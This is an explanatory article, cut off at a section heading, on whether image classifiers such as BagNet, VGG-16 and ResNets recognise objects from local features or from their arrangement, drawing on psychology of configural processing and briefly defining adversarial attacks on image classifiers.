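# Do neural networks recognise images by local features or by the whole, and does it matter for adversarial attacks?

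## What is the difference between recognising features and recognising the whole?

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bicycle", "flamingo" or "typewriter". Since 2012 neural networks have done this better than any other kind of program. A neural network is a large collection of simple, connected computing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network labels most of a set of example photographs correctly.

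A network could label an image "bicycle" in different ways. It could detect some spokes, a length of chain and a piece of tyre anywhere in the picture and add up the evidence from each. Or it could rely on how the parts are arranged, with two wheels at the ends of a frame and a saddle above. Researchers call any measurable property that a classifier uses as evidence a feature, or cue. They disagree about how large these features are and whether their arrangement matters.

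Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, argued that the standard networks of the time mostly added up small local features, and they built a network, BagNet, that can only classify images this way. A classifier that relies on small features, such as parts of a spoke or tyre, seems like an easy target for adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image to make a network mislabel it, often too slightly for a person to see.

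### From pixels to a score for each class

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional neural network, for years the standard type for images, slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). A simple nonlinear function then transforms the sum, typically by setting negative values to zero. The outputs form a new grid, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, and pooling layers in between shrink them, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Training sets the filters' weights. Early filters tend to resemble edge detectors, while later ones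 respond to patterns closer to whole objects.

The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $p_k = e^{\ell_k} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, where $\ell_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose there are only three classes, and "bicycle" has a logit of 5, "unicycle" 3 and "lawnmower" 0. The probabilities are about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. They depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to all three would change nothing. An attacker who wants "unicycle" therefore has to close a gap of 2, by lowering the "bicycle" logit or raising the "unicycle" logit.

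A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. In the first layer, a unit with a 3×3 filter has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. A unit in a second such layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer units, so its receptive field is 5×5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7×7, and pooling makes it grow faster. Near the output of an ordinary deep network, the receptive field covers most or all of the image, so the arrangement of distant parts could affect the logits. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

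The vision transformer, a newer type of network, cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, every patch takes in information from every other patch, in proportion to how relevant the two are to each other. Every unit can therefore draw on the whole image from the first layer on. Gammelli and colleagues point out that attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, so the designers have to add a code for each patch's position to preserve the layout.

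### Visual words

The leading systems before 2012 had no such stack of learnt filters. They were bags of features, an idea that came from the sorting of texts. A program can sort documents fairly well by counting how often each dictionary word occurs and throwing the word order away. O'Hara and Draper (2011), in *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval*, describe how the same trick works on pictures, given a dictionary of "visual words". In 2004 Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, had applied it to everyday objects, in four steps:

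1. A detector picks out distinctive spots in the image (about 360 per image on average in their data). A descriptor called SIFT summarises the surroundings of each spot in 128 numbers, which record how strongly brightness changes in eight directions within each cell of a 4×4 grid.
2. A clustering procedure groups the descriptors from the training images into 1,000 clusters. Each cluster is a visual word. For a new image, the program assigns every descriptor to the nearest cluster.
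3. The program counts how often each visual word occurs, which leaves 1,000 counts and nothing else.
4. A classifier, trained on the counts of labelled images, picks the class.

The team tested this on 1,776 photographs of faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, had an error rate of 15%. A simpler classifier, which treats every visual word as independent evidence, had an error rate of 28%. The support vector machine labelled 91% of the bikes correctly without any information about where the wheels were. It also labelled 34% of the phones as faces, which Csurka and colleagues attributed to the many faces in the training set. They also tried versions of the support vector machine that used combinations of counts, but the plain version, which only adds up weighted counts, did better on everything except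 cars.

Csurka and colleagues stress that the clusters, or visual words, do not necessarily correspond to nameable parts such as eyes or car wheels. The 4×4 grid inside each descriptor keeps the layout of edges within the patch, so a visual word can still capture the curve of a tyre. According to O'Hara and Draper, counting visual words loses the large-scale layout, along with the positions, sizes and orientations of the patches relative to one another.

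Csurka's team expected that as the number of categories grew, unordered patches would no longer be enough and geometry would have to be added. One way to add it is the spatial pyramid, which divides the image into quarters, divides those into quarters again, and counts the features in each region separately. O'Hara and Draper don't consider this a true bag of features, because it records roughly where things are.

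The change came with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the yearly contest built on it, in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million examples. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right class is missing from a program's five best guesses. The winning figure was 28.2% in 2010, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give 25.8% for 2011 and 16.4% for 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won. By 2017 the winner's error was 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) records strong entries using refined bags of features in every contest from 2010 to 2014, but the networks were clearly more accurate.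 The error rates could not show whether the networks had started using a new kind of evidence or had got much better at weighing the old kind.

### What psychologists mean by configural

Psychologists were debating parts and wholes, mostly using faces, long before the question arose for neural networks. Featural processing is recognition from the individual parts, regardless of their arrangement. Configural processing is recognition that depends on how the parts are arranged, but Maurer, Le Grand and Mondloch (2002) found that researchers used the term for three separate abilities and did not agree on which one it should refer to.

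- **First-order relations** are the basic layout: two eyes above a nose above a mouth. Sensitivity to them is what lets people find a face in a painting composed entirely of vegetables.
- **Holistic processing** is the binding of the parts into a single unit, so that a viewer has trouble judging any one of them alone.
- **Second-order relations** are the distances within the layout, such as the gap between the eyes. All faces share the same layout, so the distances help to tell one person from another. Adults can detect shifts of about one minute of arc, close to the limit of what the eye can resolve.

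Maurer and colleagues regard the composite effect as the most convincing evidence for holistic binding. An experimenter joins the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's and asks viewers to recognise the top half. Viewers are slower and make more mistakes than when the halves are misaligned or the whole picture is upside down. A viewer who judged features one at a time could ignore the bottom half. The same binding helps recognition in the part–whole effect, where people identify a person's nose about 10% more accurately inside that person's face than on its own. Houses and scrambled faces give no such advantage.

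An older test is to turn pictures upside down. In an experiment by Yin, described in *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception*, this badly hurt the recognition of faces but had little effect on houses and aeroplanes. Many researchers took a large inversion effect as proof of configural processing. Maurer and colleagues think that goes too far, because inversion disturbs all three abilities and sometimes featural processing too. Comparing how inversion affects the recognition of different kinds of change is more informative. Mondloch, Le Grand and Maurer (2002) showed adults pairs of faces that differed in the spacing of the features, the features themselves or the outer contour, and inversion hurt performance most when only the spacing differed.

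Human vision also uses individual features, not only their configuration. Schwaninger, Lobmaier and Collishaw found that people could still recognise previously learnt faces when these were scrambled into separate parts. Faces may also be a special case. *Effects of Part- and Whole-Object Primes on Early MEG Responses* cites the view that people recognise objects such as houses from features like doors and windows. So a network that identified bicycles from their parts would not obviously differ from a person, although people who contrast "holistic" humans with "local" machines often assume that it would.

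The tests need no access to the inside of the system, so researchers can run them on non-human subjects. Avarguès-Weber, d'Amaro and colleagues (2018), in *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, trained twelve honeybees to tell two human faces apart. The bees chose correctly 60.0% of the time when they saw only the inner part of the faces. They reached 85.5% when the correct outer part was restored around both choices, even though it gave no help in telling them apart. With the wrong outer part around the right inner features, they fell to 44.6%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. This pattern meets the criteria for holistic processing in humans, but it doesn't show how the bee's brain produces it.

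Wholes can also be studied without faces, using emergent features, which are properties of the relation between parts that no part has alone. For example, two dots define a line with an orientation, which a single dot doesn't have. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, describe experiments in which people had to find the odd one out among simple dot patterns. When the same dots were added to every pattern, the added dots carried no information about the answer on their own, but people answered 0.22 to 0.38 seconds faster if those dots created a difference in orientation, proximity or alignment.

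### Three contrasts that come apart

Arguments about networks borrow this vocabulary loosely and tend to merge three different contrasts.

*Local against global* describes how much of the image a feature covers. *Texture against shape* describes whether the feature is a surface pattern, such as fur, or a contour. These distinctions are separate because a shape can be local, like the curve of a beak, which fits in a small patch, or global, like the layout of the whole bird. An experiment showing that a network relies more on fur than on outlines therefore doesn't establish whether it can use small contours.

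*Additive against interacting* concerns how the evidence combines. Evidence is additive if each part of the image changes the class score by the same amount whatever the other parts show. Brendel and Bethge write this as an equation. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit for an image $x$, and let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be changes to well-separated places in it. Then for an additive classifier

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big].$$

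If a system recognises an image by adding up evidence from separate features, the loss from changing them all at once equals the sum of the losses from changing each one alone. Human face recognition doesn't seem to work this way. *Implications of holistic face processing in autism and schizophrenia* reports almost universal agreement among researchers that people do not perceive a face by adding up evidence from its nameable parts alone.

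An additive model, in which each part contributes to the score independently, can still be sensitive to arrangement. For example, if a spatial pyramid gives each region's counts their own weights and sums them, moving a wheel from the bottom of the picture to the top changes the score. Conversely, a bag of features with a nonlinear classifier ignores positions but can give a wheel more weight when a frame is present. Many of the old systems worked this way. Brendel and Bethge's equation holds only for bags with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence.

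### A bicycle in pieces

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle is cut into two wheels, a frame and a saddle, and three classifiers score it for "bicycle".

The *adding* classifier gives 2 points for each wheel, 3 for a frame and 1 for a saddle, wherever they appear. The *conditional* classifier uses the same points and also ignores positions, but counts at most two wheels and halves their value if there is no frame. The *relational* classifier scores only how the parts are arranged, giving 3 points for each wheel mounted at an end of the frame and 2 for a saddle on top of the frame.

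| Image | Adding | Conditional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same parts, scattered | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Saddle missing | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Frame missing | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Five wheels, nothing else | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The adding, conditional and relational classifiers are indistinguishable on ordinary photographs, so a high ImageNet score is little evidence of which one a network is. Scattering an object's parts separates the relational classifier from the other two, but separating the adding classifier from the conditional one requires removing parts or adding copies of them. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a linear bag of features, for which five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than a bicycle is.

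Removing the bicycle's frame shows what interaction means. It lowers the adding classifier's score by 3 points in any picture. It lowers the relational classifier's score by 8 points in the ordinary photograph but doesn't change it in the scattered one, where there were no relations left to lose. A strictly holistic classifier would measure only how well the picture matches the entire bicycle, with no separate score for a wheel.

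A wheel in a photograph may be far larger than the patches a local classifier uses. The classifier then relies on bits of rim and spoke, and scrambling the image leaves nearly all of these intact if the wheel moves in one piece. Cutting the image up also creates new edges along the seams. How much scrambling lowers a network's accuracy therefore depends partly on the size of the pieces.

### How an attacker alters an image

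An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier get it wrong. Attacks differ in what the attacker may change, what counts as success and what the attacker knows.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change spread over the whole input. The attacker may change every pixel, but only within a limit, such as 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. An *adversarial patch* is a visible change confined to a small region, like a sticker, where the attacker may change the pixels without limit. When a classifier scores small pieces separately, a perturbation shifts all the local scores slightly, while a patch leaves most of them alone but can push a few to extremes. If the adding classifier also scored "lawnmower" and didn't cap each piece's contribution, a sticker worth 9 points for that class would outscore a complete, undamaged bicycle.

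An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A *targeted attack* is harder because it must produce a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. Getting a classifier to label a bicycle as a unicycle may require only a very small change to the image, while getting it to answer "flamingo" may require a much larger one.

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the network's parameters, so they can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would move each logit, nudge all the pixels in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. They can send in images and observe the outputs, or build the adversarial example on a different network and hope it also works on this one. An intermediate case is an attacker who has never seen the parameters but knows which cues the classifier uses, for example that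 it relies on fur much more than on outlines. Published experiments reveal such cues for whole families of networks.

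## How well does a bag of local features classify, and do standard networks decide the same way?

Brendel and Bethge tested whether a convolutional network needs the layout of objects to do well on ImageNet by building one that cannot use it. They measured how much this reduced accuracy, then compared the network's decisions with those of ordinary networks.

### How BagNet limits each unit to a small patch

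Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a convolutional network with fifty layers. It consists mainly of blocks in which a 3×3 filter sits between two 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter doesn't widen the receptive field, because it combines only the numbers stored at a single position of the grid. Larger filters do widen it, so Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters.

The few remaining 3×3 filters set the patch size, each extending it by one grid position in every direction. The network also halves the grid's resolution at several stages, so each step on the grid covers more pixels in later layers. A unit's receptive field is 3 pixels across after the first 3×3 filter, then 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels after the next four. Brendel and Bethge trained versions that stop at 9, 17 and 33 pixels, called BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2.2% of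 a 224×224-pixel input picture, and a 17-pixel patch about 0.6%.

BagNet takes the whole image as input, like other networks. But its narrow receptive fields have the same effect as splitting the image into patches and processing each one separately, as Brendel and Bethge (2019) explain in the notes to their code.

For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers that describe its content. A linear classifier turns them into one score per class, and BagNet averages each class's scores over all the patches to get the logit. Let $f_p$ be the 2,048 numbers for patch $p$, $w_k$ the classifier's weights for class $k$, and $N$ the number of patches. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

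$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p f_p\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p w_k \cdot f_p .$$

The middle expression averages the features and then classifies the average, while the right-hand one classifies each patch and then averages the scores. They are equal because averaging and classifying are both linear. Patch $p$ therefore adds exactly $w_k \cdot f_p / N$ to the logit, whatever the other patches contain. The values in a heatmap of these contributions add up exactly to the logit.

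An unmodified ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, and researchers had already drawn heatmaps from networks of this kind. But in those networks each $f_p$ can depend on pixels from anywhere in the image, so a high value over a dog's ear may be partly due to its tail. In BagNet, each $f_p$ depends only on the pixels in its own patch, so the heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributed. It doesn't show what in the patch produced that contribution, because within a patch BagNet is as deep and nonlinear as other networks.

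Unlike Csurka's system, BagNet has no dictionary of visual words. Brendel and Bethge say they could have added one but saw no benefit for interpretability.

### How accurate it is

BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge describe this as the level of AlexNet, although AlexNet's 2012 contest entry did slightly better. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge report that the best bags of features from before deep learning reached 75%, and that VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network without residual connections, scored 90.1% in their tests. BagNet-33 therefore closes more than four-fifths of the gap between the older systems and VGG-16, without using any information about how its patches are arranged.

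A program can solve most of the ImageNet task from pieces that each cover about a fiftieth of the picture, however ordinary networks do it. This finding depends less on interpretation than the rest of the paper, because it doesn't require comparing how different networks decide. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink the feature grid less as the image passes through the network.

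Brendel and Bethge also tested how much the exact patch scores matter by setting every score above a threshold to one and every score below it to zero. With some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy of BagNet-33 stayed within 3–4% of the original. The number of patches with evidence for a class therefore seems to matter more than the strength of the evidence in each one. This is relevant to adversarial patches, since limiting each patch's score would also limit how much a sticker could add.

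### What the telling patches look like

Because each patch's contribution to the class score is exact, Brendel and Bethge could search the ImageNet validation images for the patches that score highest for a given class. The network often identifies a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold the fish up. It identifies book jackets mainly by their lettering, and it makes mistakes when t-shirts or websites show text. A flamingo's beak is strong evidence for "flamingo", but storks have similar beaks. For "groom", a high-scoring patch shows where the suit meets the neck, which also appears in pictures of many other classes.

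In BagNet's heatmaps for whole images, most of the evidence lies on or around the object, for example along the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin or on the eyes and legs of animals. In a picture of a deer, almost none of the evidence came from the forest. Some of the informative patches, such as the beak, contain local shape as well as texture.

The same method can explain errors. Brendel and Bethge looked at pictures that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 got wrong. One shows a cleaver with pieces of green cucumber, and BagNet labelled it "Granny Smith". The three highest-scoring patches show curved green edges that look like an apple when seen alone. In another picture, lettering led BagNet to label a miniskirt as a book jacket. The heatmaps only give BagNet's reasons, so VGG-16 may have got these pictures wrong for different ones.

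### Comparing BagNet with ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge acknowledge that no single number can express how similarly two networks make decisions, so they combined several comparisons, each covering a different property.

The simplest way to compare BagNets with a standard network is to correlate their logits. Across images and classes, the logits of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 correlate with VGG-16's at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88. Squaring the last figure gives about 0.77, so a straight-line prediction from BagNet-33's logits would account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in VGG-16's. But two good classifiers will always agree to some extent, since both give high scores to the right class and to classes that resemble it. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation a first hint, because it doesn't test how either network arrives at its scores.

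#### Rearranging the features

A more direct test is to move the parts of an image around. BagNet gives the same answer as long as the same patches are present, and the test is whether ordinary networks do too. Cutting up the picture isn't a clean way to do this, because the receptive fields of an ordinary network overlap and every cut changes some features. Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis method by Gatys and colleagues instead. It describes an image by its Gram matrices, one for each of several layers of VGG. If $F_{ik}$ is the output of filter $i$ at position $k$, then

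$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk} .$$

An entry is large when filters $i$ and $j$ often respond strongly at the same place. Summing over $k$ discards the locations. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its Gram matrices match those of the original. The new image has much the same local features as the original, but in a different arrangement.

VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these texturised images. Many of them are very hard for people to recognise, though Brendel and Bethge show this with examples and give no human accuracy figure. The result is good evidence that the overall layout contributes little to VGG-16's classifications, but not that its features are as small as BagNet's. The method preserves the statistics of VGG's own features, including those from layers with large receptive fields, so a medium-sized arrangement that a deep filter responds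 to can survive the scrambling.

The method doesn't work on deeper networks like ResNets and DenseNets (whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers), so there is no matching result for them. Brendel and Bethge write that the reasons are not fully understood, but suggest that deeper networks combine distant parts of the image in a more complex way. If so, the failure would be a sign that these networks are less like bags of features.

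Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found a more mundane cause, the residual connections in ResNets. They used Gram matrices to repaint photographs in the style of paintings, which also works well with VGG and badly with ResNets. Removing the residual connections from ResNet-50 drastically improved the pictures, and adding such connections to a VGG-like network ruined its pictures. The same happened even in networks with random weights, which had learnt nothing about objects.

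Wang and colleagues think the method fails on ResNets because residual connections let large activations grow from layer to layer, until a few filters dominate the Gram matrices. The method then copies the patterns these filters respond to and neglects the rest. When they smoothed the activations, ResNets produced good results too. They judged the quality of pictures, not the accuracy of classifiers, so they didn't repeat Brendel and Bethge's test. But if the architecture alone can make the method fail, we can learn little from the failure about whether a trained ResNet uses the layout of objects.

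#### Masking parts separately and together

In a BagNet, the joint effect of several changes to an image exactly equals the sum of their separate effects if the changes are further apart than the patch size, because no patch then contains two of them. To test how closely other networks follow this rule, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. This masks about a quarter of the image and leaves a gap one square wide between the masks. They recorded the drop in the logit for each mask alone and for all the masks together, and measured a network's additivity by the correlation between the sum of the separate drops and the joint drop.

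Suppose three masks on a picture of a bicycle lower the network's bicycle logit by 1, 0.5 and 0.5 when applied one at a time, for a total of 2. If applying all three together also lowers it by 2, the parts don't interact. If the combined drop is 5, the network could probably make up for one missing part with the others. The invented figures below extend this example to three images and three networks.

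| Image | Sum of the separate drops | Joint drop, network A | Joint drop, network B | Joint drop, network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Correlation with the sum | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Network A is additive, while Network C isn't and has a lower correlation. Network B violates the equation on every image but still gets a perfect correlation, because its joint drops are always exactly double the sum of its separate drops. A high correlation therefore shows that the separate effects predict the joint effect, which is slightly weaker than showing that they add up to it.

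VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks. The design makes the networks look more additive at large distances than they are, because larger squares leave room for fewer masks. A 224-pixel image has room for 196 masks of 8 pixels, 16 of 28 pixels and 4 of 56 pixels. With squares of 112 pixels there would be only one mask, and the equation would hold for any network. Some of the rise in correlation with distance is therefore automatic. This doesn't affect the differences between networks at the same distance, so the contrast between VGG-16 and the deeper networks is the more reliable finding.

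The additivity and texturising tests also measure different things. The conditional bicycle classifier would pass the texturising test and fail the additivity test, while a spatial pyramid with a linear classifier would do the reverse. VGG-16 is close to BagNet on both tests, which is much stronger evidence that it decides like BagNet than either result alone. Only the additivity test is available for ResNets and DenseNets, and it shows that they are further from BagNet than VGG-16 is.

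#### Errors and important places

Brendel and Bethge also plotted BagNet-33's accuracy on each ImageNet class against that of ordinary networks, and plotted VGG-11 against VGG-16 for comparison. Classes that were hard for one network were generally hard for the others.

The last comparison used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from another network. It covered the highest-scoring squares of 8×8 pixels one by one and measured how far the probability of the network's leading class fell. It did the same with four attribution methods, which estimate each pixel's importance from the internals of the network under test. BagNet's heatmaps were made without access to that network. The table gives the average probability that remained after 100 squares, about 13% of the image, were covered. A lower number means that the heatmap was better at locating the parts of the image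 the network relied on. DeepLIFT was the best of the four attribution methods on every network.

| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

With one exception (BagNet-33 on VGG-16), the BagNet heatmaps beat methods that had full access to the network. This is impressive, but partly reflects the weakness of those methods. Wichmann and Geirhos judge that heatmap methods don't yet explain well enough what networks have learnt. The result shows that the same places matter for BagNet and ordinary networks, but not how the networks combine the features in those places. For example, hiding a dog's eyes would hurt both a classifier that adds up features and one that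 checks whether the eyes are above the nose.

Masking affected deeper networks less. After the BagNet-17 masks, ResNet-152 still gave its leading class an average probability of 0.371, compared with 0.151 for VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge take this as a further sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. It might also mean that deeper networks detect more local features and can still classify an image when some are masked. The masking test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

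### What Brendel and Bethge concluded

According to the paper's abstract, neural networks improved on earlier bag-of-features models mostly through better fine-tuning, not a qualitatively different strategy. The discussion proposes a weaker claim, that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part", and that the similarity varies between networks. VGG-16 is the closest match, while deeper networks show stronger interactions between image parts and are less affected by small masks.

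The measurements support a resemblance to BagNet much better for VGG-16 than for ResNet-152 or DenseNet-169, but the BagNet paper's abstract lists all three as similar to BagNet, including in how image parts interact. Wichmann and Geirhos repeat the list in their review and count the result as evidence that networks lack a human-like sense of shape.

Brendel and Bethge mainly blame the task for networks' reliance on local features. If local features are enough to name an object, a network doesn't need to learn how the object's parts fit together. They think this may be why networks trained on photographs do badly on cartoons, which lack the fur and other surface details the networks depend on. They recommend new tasks that local features can't solve, and propose using BagNets to check them. A BagNet's score on a task is a lower limit on what can be achieved with patches of the size it uses.

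In *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019), including Brendel and Bethge, used a BagNet to check whether local features were enough for a task that seems to require following a line all the way round. They trained a network based on ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It did well, even when the test images had dashed distracting lines or curved outlines, but badly on some other variations, such as lines of a different colour or thickness. BagNet-33 then reached nearly 90% on the task, although it can't follow a line beyond 33 pixels. It used local clues, notably several edges close to the ends of an open outline.

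Borowski and colleagues warn that a network can be highly accurate on a task without solving it the way a person would. Similarly, two accurate networks may solve the same task differently. BagNet-33's success shows that the local clues were sufficient, but not that the ResNet used them. Borowski and colleagues say only that it might have.

### Why similar outputs don't settle the mechanism

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between statistical models, which only have to produce the right output for each input, and mechanistic models, which should also reach it through the right causal steps. BagNet-33 is a fairly good statistical model of VGG-16. To be a mechanistic model as well, it would have to respond as VGG-16 does when the features or their arrangement are changed. The texturising and additivity tests make such changes, but the logit correlation and error comparison do not.

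The error comparison is especially weak evidence, because ordinary networks make errors on similar images whatever their design. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured error consistency, the extent to which two classifiers get the same images right and wrong beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images and make their errors independently will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore match on 82% by chance, and only agreement above that level is evidence that they have something in common.

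By this measure, different convolutional networks were more consistent with one another than different people were. Networks from the same family agreed most, but agreement between families, such as ResNet and VGG, was also very high. Even CORnet-S, a recurrent network, behaved just like ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture. If nearly all networks misclassify the same images, it isn't surprising that BagNet and VGG-16 do badly on the same classes.

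The training data could be a common cause. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) suggests that datasets contain shortcuts, cues that predict the label but that a person wouldn't look for, and that any sufficiently flexible network will learn them. The fingers around the tench are an example. Consistent with this, two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on the original ImageNet photographs and the other on a version with altered textures, agreed less than two different convolutional networks trained on the same photographs.

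The same hypothesis predicts that ResNet-50 should agree more with a flexible network of a very different design than with BagNet, a close relative that can use only tiny patches. ResNet-50's errors were indeed more consistent with those of a small vision transformer than with those of BagNet-9. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* still raises the possibility that BagNet-9 is flexible enough to learn a rule close to ResNet-50's for images in which shape and texture conflict. BagNet-9 is also the most restricted of the BagNets, so the result doesn't rule out that ResNet-50 works like a bag of larger features.

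### Scrambling features inside a network

The most direct published challenge to the idea that regular networks only pool local evidence is *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2023). Farahat and colleagues accept that networks with small receptive fields do nearly as well on ImageNet as regular ones, but point out that the two may still use different strategies. If regular networks only pooled local evidence, a second network that could combine local features across the image should add very little, and it shouldn't matter whether this second network received the features in their proper places.

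To test these predictions, Farahat and colleagues trained ResNet-like networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels. The three datasets were ImageNet, a set of 37,322 animal photographs, and a set of 75,471 black-and-white sketches, which have outlines but no texture. They then froze each trained network, removed its final classifier and fed its features into a follow-up network whose receptive field covered the whole image. They trained one version of the follow-up network on features in their correct positions and another on features in a fixed shuffled order. A third version had only 1×1 filters, which added depth without combining features from different positions. Shuffling features instead of pixels avoided the artificial edges created by cutting up an image.

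The follow-up network improved accuracy a lot on sketches when the original features were small, and relatively little on animals and ImageNet. With only 1×1 filters, it helped slightly on all three. Shuffling the features reduced the gain on sketches and eliminated it on animals and ImageNet. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use the arrangement of distant features, and they do so most when texture is missing. But the ImageNet result also partly supports Brendel and Bethge, since arrangement added only a little to what the local features already provided.

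An average over ImageNet hides large differences between classes. Farahat and colleagues took follow-up networks trained on correctly placed features and shuffled the features only at test time. They divided each class's score after shuffling by its score before. For features of 11 pixels, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes, compared with 0.61 to 0.96 across the animal classes. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which all have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected.

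A network can fail on shuffled features partly because it wasn't trained on such input, so the absolute losses need some caution. The experiment that shuffled features during training avoids this problem. As a control, shuffling only between neighbouring positions did much less damage. In a separate analysis of how the 11-pixel and 227-pixel networks grouped the same images, the two networks also differed more on the classes that were sensitive to shuffling. A bag of small features may therefore be a reasonable description of how a network recognises a zebra but a poor one for a locomotive.

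Farahat and colleagues found no sign that the networks used the global shape of objects. Even for sketches, accuracy improved little once the features were larger than 47 pixels, or about 4–5% of the image. They also repeatedly cropped each picture to three-quarters of its height and width to find the smallest part that a network could still classify correctly. The network with a 227-pixel receptive field could generally classify smaller crops than the one with an 11-pixel receptive field. For a zebra, the face or a section of stripes was enough. The 11-pixel network needed more of the picture because its individual features were less reliable, so it had to combine many of them.

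## Do networks rely on texture or on local shape?

A bag of small features could contain textures, like a zebra's stripes, or small contours, like those of its face. In a better-known experiment, the laboratory that built BagNet tested which kind of feature determines a network's answer. It concluded that networks rely on texture, and this was the standard view for several years.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

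Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on pictures without texture. The networks recognised black silhouettes much less well than people did, and did even worse on edge drawings. But they had been trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because these pictures were unfamiliar. The team therefore made pictures in which shape and texture indicated different classes.

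They used style transfer, which extends the texture synthesis that Brendel and Bethge used to scramble images. The new image still has to match the Gram matrices of one picture, which supplies the style. A network's activations at each position also have to be similar to those for a second picture, which supplies the content. Using a cat as content and elephant skin as style produced a cat-shaped figure with grey, wrinkled skin, which ResNet-50 labelled an Indian elephant.

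The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 everyday classes. The animal textures were mostly skin or fur. For objects with no typical surface, such as bottles, the textures were photographs of many of the objects side by side. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly. Geirhos and colleagues combined these pictures into 1,280 images and left the 80 with matching shape and texture out of the results. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

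Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture of an image. If a network gives the shape's class for 20 images, the texture's class for 60 and some other class for 20, its shape bias is 20 out of 80, or 25%. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These scores leave out the many answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither cue.

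### Training on repainted photographs

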